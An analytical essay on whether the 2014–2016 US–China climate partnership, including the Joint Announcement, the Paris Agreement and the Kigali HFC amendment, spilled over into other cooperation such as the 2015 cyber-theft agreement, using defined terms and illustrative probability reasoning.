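# The 2014–2016 US–China climate partnership as a test of whether cooperation spreads

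## The claim that climate cooperation would build trust, and how to test it

On 12 November 2014, in Beijing, US President Barack Obama and Chinese President Xi Jinping jointly announced how far their countries would limit greenhouse gas emissions after 2020. The two countries produced over 40 per cent of the world's emissions, and their governments had spent most of the previous fifteen years in what the Asia Society's *How U.S.-China Cooperation Spurred Global Momentum on Climate Change* called "mutual scapegoating". The US–China Joint Announcement on Climate Change (the Joint Announcement) began two years in which climate was the part of the relationship that worked best. The Paris Agreement was reached during this period, in December 2015.

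US and Chinese officials wrote that working together on climate would build trust between their governments and open the way to cooperation on other matters. Whether this happened is still important because people now have similar hopes for the two governments' official talks on the risks of artificial intelligence, which began in 2024 and were relaunched in 2026.

### What officials promised

The idea that climate cooperation would build trust is older than the partnership. Todd Stern, Obama's special envoy for climate change, recalled raising it with his Chinese counterpart, Xie Zhenhua, at their first meeting in March 2009 (Georgetown University, *Todd Stern*, 2019, podcast interview). The two countries were in conflict over the South China Sea, human rights, currency and many other issues, and Stern wanted climate to become a "positive pillar" of the relationship, good for the two countries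 "as a bilateral matter" as well as for the climate. The same year, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2009), chaired by John Kerry, reported that climate and clean-energy collaboration could "strengthen and deepen" relations with China.

By July 2009 the two governments had agreed in a memorandum that climate cooperation could become "a pillar of the bilateral relationship", "build mutual trust and respect", and serve as a basis for constructive engagement "for years to come" (USC US-China Institute, *US-China Memorandum of Understanding to Enhance Cooperation on Climate Change*, 2009). The better-known joint statement that Obama and Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao, issued that November does not repeat that sentence (Obama administration, *Joint Statement by the United States of America*, 2009). Its section on "strategic trust" deals mainly with Taiwan, sovereignty, respect for "core interests",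 nuclear targeting and security in outer space. The climate section comes three headings later and does not mention trust.

The two governments made the strongest official version of the claim in April 2013, when they set up the Climate Change Working Group, a standing body for practical projects under Stern and Xie. Their *Joint China-US Statement on Climate Change* (China Daily, 2013) repeated the words about a pillar and mutual trust. It added that climate work could "pave the way for a stronger overall collaboration", which must mean collaboration beyond climate.

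After that, the claim narrowed. In July 2014 the U.S.-China Climate Change Working Group (2014) credited itself with advancing "mutual trust between the two countries on climate change", which limits the trust to one subject. In September 2015, Obama and Xi's *U.S.-China Joint Presidential Statement on Climate Change* (2015) called climate "a new pillar". The following March, the Obama administration's *Joint Statement by President Obama and President Xi Jinping of China* (2016) called it "a pillar" and an "enduring legacy", and that September the White House's *U.S.-China Climate Change Cooperation Outcomes* (2016) called it a "central pillar". Calling climate a pillar means that it matters to the relationship, but doesn't predict that anything else will go better. Xi may have come a little closer to such a prediction in Paris. According to *China crucial climate partner* (Hua, 2015), Stern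 told reporters that Xi had called climate a "bright spot" and an illustration of how the two powers should deal with each other generally.

This wording may not mean much, since "mutual trust" is stock diplomatic language. In 2009, officials said the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, the annual cabinet-level talks, was meant partly to "enhance mutual trust", according to a statement held by the St. Louis Fed. But some people outside government also believed the idea. In *Exploring the Frontiers of U.S.-China Strategic Cooperation* (November 2014), Hart, Wang and colleagues saw a chance to use energy and climate work to upgrade relations "across the board", and reported a growing view in both capitals that no other track could reliably deliver anything new. The Center on Global Energy Policy was still making a version of the argument around the change of US administration in January 2021.

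### Kerry's narrower promise

US–China relations in 2013 and 2014 combined friendly summits with open quarrels. In June 2013 Xi met Obama at the Sunnylands estate in California and pressed for a "new type of major power relations", meaning no conflict or confrontation, mutual respect and "win-win cooperation". In May 2014 the United States indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking American companies, and Beijing suspended the two governments' dialogue on cyber security. China was also reportedly speeding up land reclamation in the South China Sea, where several of its neighbours have rival claims, despite American calls for a halt. Bonnie Glaser, a China specialist at a Washington think tank, told the Associated Press that the administration's attempts to change these policies weren't "having much impact" (Pennington 2014, *Kerry urges US-China cooperation on climate change*).

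Eight days before the Joint Announcement, Kerry, now Secretary of State, described American policy toward China in a speech, *Remarks on U.S.-China Relations* (Kerry, 2014). He said the policy was both to manage differences and to work together where interests align. He went through maritime claims, the theft of trade secrets and human rights, and insisted each time that Washington would not simply agree to disagree. He then said that such differences "must not prevent us from acting cooperatively in other areas", including climate.

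Kerry was promising to protect climate cooperation from other disputes, and did not say that it would ease them. At one point in the speech he did describe cooperation spreading, but it began with a hard issue. He said a peaceful settlement of claims in the South China Sea would bring "more opportunity for cooperation in other areas".

Kerry's promise is also hard to reconcile with the one from 2013. If a government persuades its counterpart to treat climate as a separate matter, it weakens its own case that goodwill on climate should help on hacking. Officials can want to keep other disputes out of climate talks and still want goodwill from those talks to spread, but they then need to explain why the separation should work in only one direction.

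Chinese writers give two reasons to doubt that climate cooperation would build trust. Li Junfeng, who headed a climate institute inside China's state planning agency, described climate as a field of mutual benefit, unlike the areas where the two countries were at odds, according to Dialogue Earth's *US-China joint climate projects can help raise sights of global deal*. If climate cooperation went well because the two countries' interests already overlapped, it is a poor guide to areas where they don't. Chen (2021), in *China-U.S. Strategic Collaboration*, wrote that when the two countries worked together against the Soviet Union in the 1980s, Beijing never expected this to win American respect for its other core interests. Chen was writing after four bad years in the relationship, so hindsight may have made this claim stronger.

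Chen thinks the climate projects did build trust among the officials in charge of environment, energy and transport. Those officials don't negotiate over warships or stolen trade secrets. For their trust to matter there, it would have to spread to the two presidents, or at least their security advisers, and change what they were willing to risk. Trust had limits even within climate policy. Wang Ke of Renmin University, a contributor to the collection by Hart and colleagues, saw "a deep gulf of mistrust" over how to divide responsibility for emissions between rich and developing countries.

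### Six terms

Telling these possibilities apart takes a small vocabulary.

- *Spillover* is cooperation on one issue making cooperation on another more likely than it would otherwise have been. If Stern and Xie had used their friendship to get the suspended cyber dialogue going again, that would count.
- *Reverse spillover* is a quarrel on one issue damaging cooperation on another. Beijing cut off contacts across the board after American forces mistakenly bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, as the host of the Georgetown University podcast, who helped prepare the meeting that restarted them, recalled.
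- *Compartmentalisation* is deliberately keeping an issue apart, so that disputes elsewhere neither help nor harm it. Kerry tried this again as President Biden's climate envoy in April 2021, when he went to Shanghai to carve out climate as what Cao (2021), in *Managing Climate 'Coopetition'*, called a "separate, stand-alone issue".
- *Linkage* is making progress on one issue an explicit condition for progress on another. Beijing would be using it if it refused to schedule a climate meeting until Washington cancelled an arms sale to Taiwan.
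- A *common cause* is a third factor that produces several agreements at once without one causing another. An approaching summit is the usual suspect, since both governments want something to announce.
- A *restraint cost* is pressure on other issues that a government holds back in order to protect a cooperative project. An administration would pay one if it shelved sanctions over hacking for fear of losing a climate deal.

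An episode can fall under more than one heading. Chen cites the aftermath of the Belgrade bombing as a success because leaders on both sides decided to go ahead with talks on China's entry to the World Trade Organization despite the bombing. Beijing first let the dispute stop everything, then kept the trade talks separate from it. Restraint costs are the hardest of the six to observe because they consist of things a government didn't do. They should still be counted, since a climate partnership could produce some spillover and still not be worthwhile if it required silence on other issues.

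### Four checks

Spillover is defined by comparison with what would have happened without climate cooperation, which nobody can observe. But one can ask the same four questions about every agreement that climate cooperation might have helped bring about.

The climate partnership can't have started any talks that were under way before the Working Group of April 2013, though it may have sped them up. The joint statement of November 2009 is a convenient baseline. By then Obama and Hu had already agreed to speed up negotiations on an investment treaty, increase military exchanges, deepen cooperation against influenza and other infectious diseases, and work together on Iran and North Korea. Their list doesn't include commercial hacking, so the timing is more compatible with a climate effect on that subject.

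One way to test the claim is to look at the motives the negotiators gave. Speakers at a signing ceremony flatter everyone, so later interviews are better evidence, especially interviews with people who would gain by giving climate the credit. Ceremonial remarks can still be informative. At the press conference after the Joint Announcement, Obama attributed the new military agreements to "surfacing" differences and then dealing with them, according to the transcript kept by The American Presidency Project. He called the carbon deal an example of why a strong relationship was so critical. His account puts the relationship before the climate deal, the reverse of the order the spillover claim requires.

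One test is whether climate officials or channels played any part, for example whether Stern, Xie or the Working Group carried a message, lent a contact or supplied a model for other officials' talks. The presence of a senior figure with a climate role is not enough, because such people also work on other issues. John Podesta, a counsellor to Obama who worked on climate, also went to Beijing in October 2014 for a conference on Afghanistan. Kerry, as Secretary of State, was involved in nearly everything.

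Whether an agreement outlasted the climate partnership bears more on what the agreement was worth than on what caused it. If it survived the breakdown of presidential climate cooperation in 2017, it plainly didn't depend on that cooperation to continue, though the cooperation might still have helped start it. An agreement that ended at the same time might have lost that support, or might have ended because of the same general worsening of relations that stopped the climate work.

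### Why agreements at summits are weak evidence

At their November 2014 summit, Xi and Obama announced climate targets alongside two military confidence-building measures (agreed practices meant to lower the risk of accidental conflict), ten-year visas for business travellers and tourists, an understanding on tariffs for technology products, and a push to advance the investment treaty. This range of announcements might at first suggest that goodwill on climate was spreading to other issues.

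Some invented numbers show why that conclusion would be hasty. Suppose there are only two explanations for a new agreement, spillover from climate and a common cause such as the summit, and that an observer begins by thinking them equally likely. Suppose also that an agreement of this kind would appear 60 per cent of the time if spillover were at work, and 50 per cent of the time if the summit alone were. The agreement appears. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the chance that spillover is the right explanation is now

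(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.30 / 0.55 ≈ 0.55.

The observer has moved only from 50 per cent to about 55, because the agreement was nearly as likely either way.

Several agreements from the same summit aren't much stronger evidence than one. A summit that pushes officials to finish one text also pushes them to finish the others that week, so after the first agreement, the common-cause explanation would lead us to expect roughly the rest. Treating four agreements as independent evidence would therefore be a mistake, though it would raise the figure to about 67 per cent.

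Summits probably worked this way. Stern described the annual Strategic and Economic Dialogue as an "action-forcing event", useful because it obliged both sides to have something new to announce. By his account, the Joint Announcement began early in 2014, when his team suggested that the two countries reveal their targets together at the presidents' meeting that November. The two sides then shaped the agreement to fit that date. Hart and colleagues worried at the time that climate projects might produce only "a steady stream of deliverables for high-level meetings".

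Evidence from the other checks can change the odds much more. If Xie had personally carried the proposal that unlocked a non-climate agreement, and the chance of this happening were 30 per cent under spillover and 5 per cent under a common cause (again, invented numbers), an observer who started at even odds would now put the probability of spillover at about 86 per cent. Because summit evidence is weak, a stalled negotiation also does little to refute spillover. Had the 60-per-cent agreement failed to appear, the observer's estimate would have dropped only to about 44 per cent.

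## How the climate partnership was made, 2013–2016

Obama and Xi's first climate agreement was about refrigerants. Manufacturers had adopted hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) for air conditioners and refrigerators because these gases don't harm the ozone layer, and people only later realised how strongly they warm the climate. Todd Stern began negotiating over HFCs with Xie Zhenhua in Beijing in 2013, and they continued by phone until the Sunnylands summit that June. There the presidents agreed to control HFCs through the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Stern told Georgetown University that this short text was the summit's biggest single result. The presidents agreed on a second short text at the G20 meeting in St Petersburg in September.

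Relations between the two climate teams had been much worse a few years earlier. At the UN climate conference in Copenhagen in 2009, Obama had to walk uninvited into a meeting of the Chinese, Indian, Brazilian and South African leaders to get a deal. At UN talks in Tianjin a year later, Stern accused China of shirking its responsibility, and China's chief negotiator, Su Wei, compared him to a pig. In 2013, Kerry and Foreign Minister Wang Yi promised to work together on warming. The South China Morning Post recalled both episodes in its coverage, and a former negotiator told the paper that whoever helped draft the statement could not have been in Copenhagen.

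### Nine months in secret

In January 2014 Kerry called Stern to his office and asked what they should do next. Stern liked his team's idea of announcing the two targets together, but he doubted that Beijing would want to be seen "walking down the aisle" with Washington because of its ties to other developing countries.

Jeff Goodell, a journalist who travelled with the American delegation to Beijing that July, reconstructed the talks in Rolling Stone's *The Secret Deal to Save the Planet* (2014). Stern phoned Xie from Seoul in February, argued that an ambitious deal would build momentum for Paris, and found him interested. A few days later Kerry put the idea to Xi and other Chinese leaders. Podesta, Obama's counsellor, recalled that they were interested but not eager. The only public result of Kerry's visit was a joint statement, published by China's Foreign Ministry (2014), in which the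 two countries promised to share information about their plans for emissions after 2020. The Working Group was to handle the exchange, which gave officials a routine reason to compare plans.

In mid-March Obama wrote privately to Xi about North Korea, the South China Sea and climate. Podesta summed up the climate message as "this could be meaningful" if both countries made serious contributions. In June the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed the Clean Power Plan, a rule to cut carbon emissions from power plants. With the proposal, American negotiators could show that Obama was able to act without Congress.

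At the Strategic and Economic Dialogue in July, Stern and Podesta spent a full day going over economic models and technologies with Chinese officials. They met Xie and Vice Premier Zhang Gaoli, and heard that a deal might be possible, but not until 2015. On the last day, Stern told Goodell he didn't know whether China would offer a limit on carbon, a limit on coal or a quota for renewable energy.

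Obama sent a second letter in the first week of September. It was two pages long and outlined what his November visit could achieve, with emphasis on the climate announcement. Xi then sent Zhang to the UN climate summit in New York instead of attending himself, which some outsiders took as a bad sign. Zhang asked to see Obama and told him that Xi had decided to make the deal and wanted to announce it in Beijing.

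China did not propose figures until the last week of October, when Stern and Podesta returned to Beijing. It offered to peak its carbon dioxide emissions by 2030. The Americans wanted an earlier date, but Chinese officials replied that the Communist Party's Standing Committee had already approved 2030. The Americans then asked China to publish an internal goal of getting 20 per cent of its energy from sources other than fossil fuels. Chinese officials hesitated, and they wanted language on the duties of rich and poor countries that the Americans couldn't accept. Stern and Podesta went home without an agreement.

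According to Politico's *The climate deal that almost wasn't* (2014), the two sides were still bargaining a day before Obama left for Beijing, and it was unclear until shortly before take-off whether there would be a joint announcement. In the final exchanges, China agreed to publish the 20 per cent goal, to try to peak its emissions early, and to present its target as part of a longer move away from carbon. The Americans accepted wording that preserved a distinction between developed and developing countries. Scientific American's *World's Largest Polluters Strike Deal to Curb Global Warming* reports that Obama and Xi talked for five hours on the evening before the announcement, two more than planned, and that they also discussed trade and maritime disputes.

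The climate talks were secret and finished late, which makes spillover at this summit less likely. Most officials working on visas or tariffs that autumn can't have been encouraged by an unfinished climate deal they hadn't heard of. If goodwill from the climate talks did influence the other agreements of November 2014, it must have done so through the presidents and the few advisers who knew about both.

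### The terms, and why they needed little trust

The *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change* (2014) sets out both countries' targets in one paragraph. The United States intended to cut its emissions to 26–28 per cent below their 2005 level by 2025, and to make best efforts to reach 28 per cent. China intended its CO2 emissions to peak around 2030 and to make best efforts to peak early, but the announcement does not specify a peak level. China also intended to raise the share of non-fossil fuels in its primary energy (energy before it is converted into electricity or petrol) to around 20 per cent by 2030.

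The White House's *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change and Clean Energy Cooperation* described what the two countries' climate targets would require. American emissions would have to fall by 2.3–2.8 per cent a year between 2020 and 2025, about twice the 1.2 per cent average for 2005–2020. China would have to build another 800–1,000 gigawatts of nuclear, wind, solar and other zero-emission capacity, close to the total generating capacity of the United States.

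Each government had nonetheless chosen its own target. According to Boullenois's *Anticipating COP 21*, Xie told the Chinese magazine Caixin that the two countries had devised their targets independently and that these weren't subject to negotiation. Chinese think tanks had estimated that emissions would probably peak between 2025 and 2035, or in 2040 if the government took no special measures. The central government combined their studies and chose 2030. Xie's account fits poorly with Podesta's memory of pressing for an earlier date. The Americans probably tried to change the date, failed, and got better wording and a published energy goal instead.

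The Joint Announcement contains no penalties or inspections, and neither country's pledge is conditional on the other's. Some simple algebra shows why an arrangement like this needs little trust. Let *c* be the cost to a government of keeping its pledge, and *b* the benefit it gets at home whatever the other country does. Let *g* be the extra gain if both countries keep their word, such as a global agreement that others take seriously, and *p* the government's estimate of the chance that its counterpart will do so. Keeping the pledge is worthwhile if *b* + *pg* is at least as large as *c*, which means

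*p* ≥ (*c* − *b*) / *g*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *c* is 10, *b* is 8 and *g* is 20. The government then needs to believe there is at least a 10 per cent chance that the other side will perform. If *b* is zero, that minimum rises to 50 per cent. Burning less coal cleans the air at home, so *b* is large. A government that promises to stop stealing foreign trade secrets gets almost no benefit at home from doing so.

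The timetable left the United States somewhat exposed, since its target fell due five years before China's. Charles Krauthammer, a conservative columnist, called the deal the most one-sided since the sale of Manhattan. But the administration had based its target on existing law and wanted the cuts anyway. China also couldn't leave its whole effort to the end. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse told Goodell that the critics must be picturing Chinese leaders building 1,000 gigawatts of clean energy on the last night of 2029.

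The negotiators had to trust each other not to leak. They also had to believe that the other side's offer was serious, because neither president wanted to be associated with an embarrassing offer. This was much less than the general trust officials had said climate work would build. Obama and Xi made the deal despite what Orville Schell, a China specialist at the Asia Society, saw as a "lack of trust" between them and "a paranoid attitude toward each other".

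An agreement that needs so little trust also does little to build it. When a government keeps a promise it already wanted to keep, others have little reason to think it will keep inconvenient ones. The targets were also not due until 2025 and 2030, long after the other negotiations of the Obama years.

### Six words about rich and poor countries

The wording about developed and developing countries was harder to settle than the form of the pledges, because the two governments had fought over it since the 1990s. The UN climate convention of 1992 divided countries into these two groups. Its principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" meant that all countries should act on climate, but not in the same way. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set specific targets only for developed countries. Stern called this division a "firewall" and complained that Kyoto had no provision for a country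 to cross it as it grew richer.

The US Senate had already passed a resolution against any agreement that left developing countries out, and President George W. Bush withdrew from the Kyoto process in 2001. By about 2006 China had become the world's largest emitter, but the firewall still exempted it from targets. Beijing wanted to keep two tracks in later talks, while Washington wanted one agreement that covered everybody.

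In the Joint Announcement, the presidents kept the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" and added the phrase "in light of different national circumstances". This let China say that the principle it had defended for two decades was intact, while the United States could say that a country's duties now depended on its changing circumstances rather than on a list drawn up in 1992.

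Supporters on both sides claimed a win. According to Boullenois, researchers at a Chinese government climate centre considered American acceptance of the principle a huge gain, more important than the figures and dates. Friedman (2014) reported in *Led by US, China, Diplomats Teeter on the Edge* that, at UN talks in Lima that December, representatives of both rich and poor countries said things had changed when Xi vowed to peak emissions without demanding aid in return. *The Path to Paris* (2021), a Chinese analysis from China-US Focus, judged that the outcomes on this and other disputed points had generally tilted towards the American position. The ambiguity seems to have been useful because China could change its policy without giving up what it had always said.

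When the Lima talks stalled soon after the announcement, Xie went to the office of Christiana Figueres, the UN climate chief, at three in the morning. He urged her to use the US–China agreement to break the deadlock, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday. She spent two hours going back and forth between the two delegations until they had a deal. The US–China agreement plainly made the Lima deal more likely, through Xie's intervention, although both were about climate.

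### What each government wanted

Xie told Caixin that pressure at home counted for more than pressure from abroad. He said the economy relied too heavily on natural resources and heavy smog had made the public far more aware of the environment. One study linked air pollution to 1.2 million premature deaths in China in 2010. Max Baucus, the American ambassador, told Goodell that China's leaders would face "a social revolt" if they didn't deal with the pollution. China-US Focus adds that slower growth had exposed excess capacity in coal and steel, which made it cheaper to limit carbon, and that the government had stopped judging local officials mainly on economic growth.

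Smog and climate change are different problems, and a government can reduce smog by putting filters on its coal plants. Li Shuo, then a Greenpeace campaigner in Beijing, said that air and water pollution were the more immediate worries in China. But most of that pollution came from coal, and American negotiators argued that cutting carbon would clean the air and make the regime more secure.

Obama's motives were also largely domestic. Climate legislation had failed in the Senate in 2010, and after his re-election he turned to executive rules and hired Podesta to drive them. Opponents often argued that American cuts were pointless while China did nothing, and a Chinese target greatly weakened that argument. The deal was fragile because it needed no vote in Congress. David Victor, a political scientist, wondered at the time whether it was "an Obama climate agreement or a U.S. climate agreement".

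These motives explain why each government had a target to offer, but not why they announced their targets together, or why China announced its target in November 2014 when its officials had talked about doing so in 2015. The partnership probably brought China's announcement forward by some months, made the 20 per cent goal public and gave other countries an example to follow. Persuading China to limit its emissions in the first place would have been a much larger achievement, but the evidence that the partnership did this is weak.

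Goodell also mentions in passing that when Stern made his first call, the State Department team sensed that the Chinese were looking for common ground to improve relations. If the team was right, Beijing cooperated on climate because it already wanted better relations, which is the reverse of the usual story.

The report is weak evidence on its own because it gives unnamed American officials' impression of what Chinese officials wanted. The version printed in Hong Kong, Goodell's *How a deal was sealed*, omits the sentence, perhaps only to save space. *Getting past "You go first"*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, also lists the wish to improve relations on an uncontroversial issue among the causes of the deal, but it takes its list from earlier reporting by Goodell, so it isn't independent evidence.

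China-US Focus offers better support. It says that leaders in both capitals wanted practical cooperation that could steady the relationship as disputes over the East and South China Seas, cyber security and trade rules worsened after 2013. Stern also remembered thinking that the Chinese might see his proposal in "a kind of broader context that would appeal".

But Beijing was in no hurry for most of 2014. If better relations had been its main aim, it might have accepted the idea in February. The wish for better relations was perhaps strong enough to keep the idea under consideration, and the approach of a summit hosted by Xi in Beijing then forced a decision. Goodell thought the Chinese clearly wanted "something big to announce" there.

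If Beijing already wanted better relations, that wish helped cause both the climate deal and the agreements announced with it. Spillover would still be possible, because a government that wants to repair a relationship needs a success, and success on climate may have encouraged it to try cooperating on other issues.

### What Stern and Xie's friendship did

Stern told NewsChina in *Cooler Relations (II)* that he reckoned he and Xie had met more than a hundred times. They visited each other's home towns, and Stern took Xie to a baseball game in Chicago. In 2009 Xie told Stern that China could not agree to a 50 per cent cut in emissions by 2050, and Stern replied that he wouldn't push him on it. Stern said at the University of Chicago that Xie cited this exchange for years as an example of their unusual relationship.

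However, the friendship began in March 2009, before the bitter meetings in Copenhagen and Tianjin. At the end of the Copenhagen talks, Premier Wen Jiabao accepted a compromise with Obama on reporting emissions. Xie, red in the face, objected loudly in Chinese. Obama asked what Xie was saying, and Wen answered, "Not important." A friendly counterpart was evidently not enough when his superiors disagreed with him, though in this case Wen was more willing to compromise than Xie.

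The friendship continued between 2010 and 2013, while Xi took over in Beijing, Obama won a second term, Kerry became Secretary of State, and smog became a political problem. These changes are more likely to explain the breakthrough than the friendship does. In 2014, Beijing replied only after Obama had sent two letters, and the Standing Committee approved the date for China's emissions peak.

Trust between the envoys helped them find out which positions were firm. Stern described "drilling" until each knew what the other's government could never accept, so that they could look for terms within those limits. Trust probably also helped them keep the secret. Stern said such agreements don't happen just because two people get on, "but it helps". He describes trust being useful only within the climate talks.

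### From Washington to Paris and Hangzhou

When Xi came to Washington in September 2015, each government had progress to report. The United States had completed the Clean Power Plan, which aimed to cut carbon dioxide from power plants to 32 per cent below 2005 levels by 2030. China planned to start a national emissions trading system in 2017 and to cut its emissions per unit of GDP by 60–65 per cent from 2005 levels by 2030. The United States had already pledged $3 billion to the UN-backed Green Climate Fund, and China now promised 20 billion yuan to help other developing countries. China was giving climate money while still counting as a developing country, which further blurred the old division between developed and developing countries.

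In their climate statement from that visit, Obama and Xi agreed that the Paris text should reflect differences between countries "in relevant elements of the agreement in an appropriate manner". In practice, negotiators could now settle those differences topic by topic instead of applying a single division between countries throughout the treaty. The presidents also supported a stronger system for reporting and reviewing countries' actions, with flexibility for developing countries that needed it. They said this system would "build mutual trust and confidence". Such trust comes from checking what others have done, and it could in principle work between governments that dislike each other.

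By the time the Paris conference opened that November, more than 180 countries had put forward targets, and Stern regarded the Joint Announcement as the most important single event in bringing that about. The Paris Agreement also let each country set its own target, and its text repeated the six words about national circumstances. American and Chinese negotiators were still bargaining hard two days before the conference ended. In *The Paris Agreement and China's Imprint*, Xie (2021) credits the joint statements with contributing to the final text on differentiation and transparency, and describes how the two delegations worked closely to remove the last obstacles.

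In March 2016 the presidents announced that both countries would sign the Paris Agreement on 22 April. On 3 September, in Hangzhou, they gave UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon the documents formally joining their countries to it. The agreement could take effect only after at least 55 countries, producing at least 55 per cent of global emissions, had joined, and the two largest emitters brought that much closer by joining together. It came into force on 4 November 2016, four days before the US presidential election.

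### The rest of the summit lists

Climate was one item among many at both of the big summits. The military, visa, tariff and investment agreements of November 2014 came with several others, according to The White House's *President Obama's Visit to China* (2014), Lawrence, Leggett and Morrison (2014), in *President Obama's November 2014 Visit to China*, and Xi's remarks in the Public Papers of the Presidents (2014):

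- **Ebola:** joint work on supplies and treatment facilities in Liberia.
- **Terrorism:** more exchange of information, and action against foreign fighters and their funding.
- **Weapons proliferation:** deeper cooperation in a working group that had first met on 3 November.
- **Afghanistan:** a three-way dialogue with the Afghan government.
- **Wildlife:** action against illegal trade, from source to consumer.
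- **Law enforcement:** cooperation on fugitives, counterfeit goods and corruption.

The main additions in September 2015 were:

- **Cyber theft:** a promise not to steal trade secrets for commercial gain.
- **Military safety:** new annexes on encounters in the air and on crisis communication.
- **Afghanistan:** continued cooperation on reconstruction, according to The White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015).
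- **Ivory:** near-complete bans on import and export.
- **Nuclear security:** a regular bilateral dialogue.

Beijing Review (2014) reported that observers found the first list "surprisingly long" and saw in it a new type of relationship between major countries. But a summit deadline tends to produce a long list whatever happens on climate. Lawrence and colleagues reported that a senior American official attributed all the 2014 agreements to a general wish for a relationship not defined by disagreements. That wish is another common cause of the agreements, and it gives climate no special role.

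### Kigali and aviation

At Hangzhou the presidents also backed two other climate agreements, which governments adopted that October. The first, adopted in Montreal, was a scheme requiring airlines to offset some of the growth in emissions from international flights. The second, adopted in Kigali, Rwanda, was an amendment to the Montreal Protocol to phase down HFCs. These agreements are the most plausible cases of spillover so far, if spillover can include cooperation between related parts of climate policy.

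Both negotiations began before the partnership. The United States, Canada and Mexico had been proposing an HFC amendment since before 2013, and governments had argued about aviation emissions for even longer. The partnership could still have changed China's position, but on HFCs that position had already changed by June 2013, more than a year before the Joint Announcement. Cooperation on HFCs may therefore have influenced the partnership more than the partnership influenced it. Stern says Kerry asked him what to do next because of the success in 2013, and the answer was the joint targets. This is first-hand testimony that one piece of cooperation led to another, though Stern has a stake in the story.

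Climate officials' role is easy to establish. Stern and Xie had negotiated the Sunnylands text themselves, and the Working Group had its own strand on HFCs. In September 2015 the presidents listed the Montreal Protocol and the UN's aviation body among the forums where the two countries would coordinate on climate. At Hangzhou, the White House recorded support for an early date for developing countries to freeze their use of HFCs, and for more money from rich countries to help them. The Montreal Protocol already gave developing countries similar duties to rich ones with about a ten-year delay, so negotiators had a model for sharing the burden that both governments could accept.

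Spillover within climate policy is therefore likely for HFCs. The case for aviation is weaker because the evidence is mostly joint statements and reveals little about why Beijing agreed. In both cases, the same officials were working on closely related problems, under the same two presidents and before the same change of administration. Extending cooperation to these issues was a much smaller step than extending it to the two countries' navies or intelligence services would have been.

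After the partnership ended, China accepted the Kigali Amendment in 2021, and the US Senate approved it in 2022 with votes from both parties. The aviation scheme also went ahead, but China stayed out of the voluntary phases that began in 2021, although it had said at Hangzhou that it expected to be an early participant.

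## The 2015 cyber agreement

On 25 September 2015, during Xi's state visit to Washington, Obama announced that the two governments had agreed not to hack companies for commercial gain. Of the agreements of these years, this is the strongest candidate for spillover from climate cooperation. The same two presidents made it, ten months after the Joint Announcement and on the same day as a further climate statement. It also dealt with one of the two countries' worst disputes, and Xi had to promise not to do something his government had always denied doing.

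### A working group that lasted thirteen months

In April 2013, Kerry announced a working group on cyber security during the same trip to Beijing that produced the Climate Change Working Group. Two months earlier, the security firm Mandiant had publicly traced years of theft from companies to a unit of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military. Obama planned to confront Xi about the theft at Sunnylands that June, but by then Edward Snowden was leaking details of American spying. FireEye, which had since bought Mandiant, wrote in *Redline Drawn* (2016) that the leaks weakened Washington's case. According to the Los Angeles Times (2017), the presidents agreed only to negotiate what Obama called "common approaches".

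On 19 May 2014 the US Justice Department indicted five PLA officers. Prosecutors accused them of breaking into U.S. Steel's computers during trade disputes and of stealing plans for Westinghouse power plants and manufacturing data on solar panels. The United States had never before charged another government's personnel with commercial hacking. China denied the charges and suspended the working group. Robert Silvers, a former Homeland Security official, told the Los Angeles Times that talks on the subject "iced over".

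The indictments didn't stop the secret climate talks, so the hacking dispute didn't spill over into climate. But the Joint Announcement didn't repair the cyber talks either. On 22 September 2015, three days before the cyber agreement, Obama's deputy national security adviser Ben Rhodes called cyber an issue "where we have not made the progress that we've wanted to make" (*On-the-Record Conference Call by Ben Rhodes*, 2015). Climate goodwill should have been at its strongest in the ten months after the Joint Announcement, yet the two countries made almost no progress on hacking until the last few weeks of that period.

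### The weeks before the state visit

In April 2015 Obama signed an order that let him freeze the property of foreigners who hacked American targets or profited from the hacking. In June, US officials said Chinese hackers had stolen security-clearance files from the federal Office of Personnel Management. The files held personal, financial and biometric details of more than 22 million current and former employees.

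The breach caused an uproar, but American officials regarded it as ordinary spying. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said he "kind of salutes them for what they did", as the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, noted. The administration wanted China to stop stealing from companies.

National Security Adviser Susan Rice went to Beijing on 28–29 August to prepare for Xi's visit. The official account, *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Ned Price* (Price, 2015), lists climate among the subjects for cooperation and cyber among the differences. *Xi's First State Visit to US* (Glaser and Vitello, 2016) says Rice apparently warned her hosts that failure to curb commercial theft would mar the summit. A news report, *U.S. threat of sanctions against Chinese firms leads to cybersecurity agreement* (2015), cites American and Chinese sources for a more specific threat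 to sanction at least 25 Chinese companies. On 30 August the Washington Post reported that the White House was drawing up a list of targets. Glaser and Vitello believe officials timed this leak to force the issue before Xi arrived.

Xi sent a special envoy, Meng Jianzhu, the Politburo member in charge of domestic security. The Diplomat (2015) reported that Meng arrived on 9 September with officials from the ministries of public security, state security and justice and from the internet regulator. He brought a message that China was willing to stop using state resources to steal American business secrets. The two sides still hadn't settled the details the night before he was due to leave. Junior Chinese officials went to the White House at nine that evening, but a problem at the Secret Service gatehouse kept them out, so they negotiated with their American counterparts at a Marriott hotel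 until three in the morning.

The Americans' insistence that Xi make the promise publicly nearly wrecked the deal. He finally made it in a speech in Seattle on 22 September. The Americans said privately that they would not pursue sanctions.

### The terms

The central promise, in the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015) on the visit, is that neither government will "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets and confidential business information, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". This wording is narrow. It covers only theft by computer, not secrets stolen by a bribed engineer, and it excludes private hackers whose work the government doesn't knowingly support. Xi told Obama that he couldn't guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people, and Obama accepted this at *The President’s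 News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015).

The two governments also agreed to:

- answer each other's requests for help with cybercrime promptly, and cooperate with investigations as far as their own laws allowed
- hold a ministerial dialogue twice a year, starting before the end of 2015, with a hotline for urgent cases
- set up a group of senior experts to discuss rules for how states should behave online.

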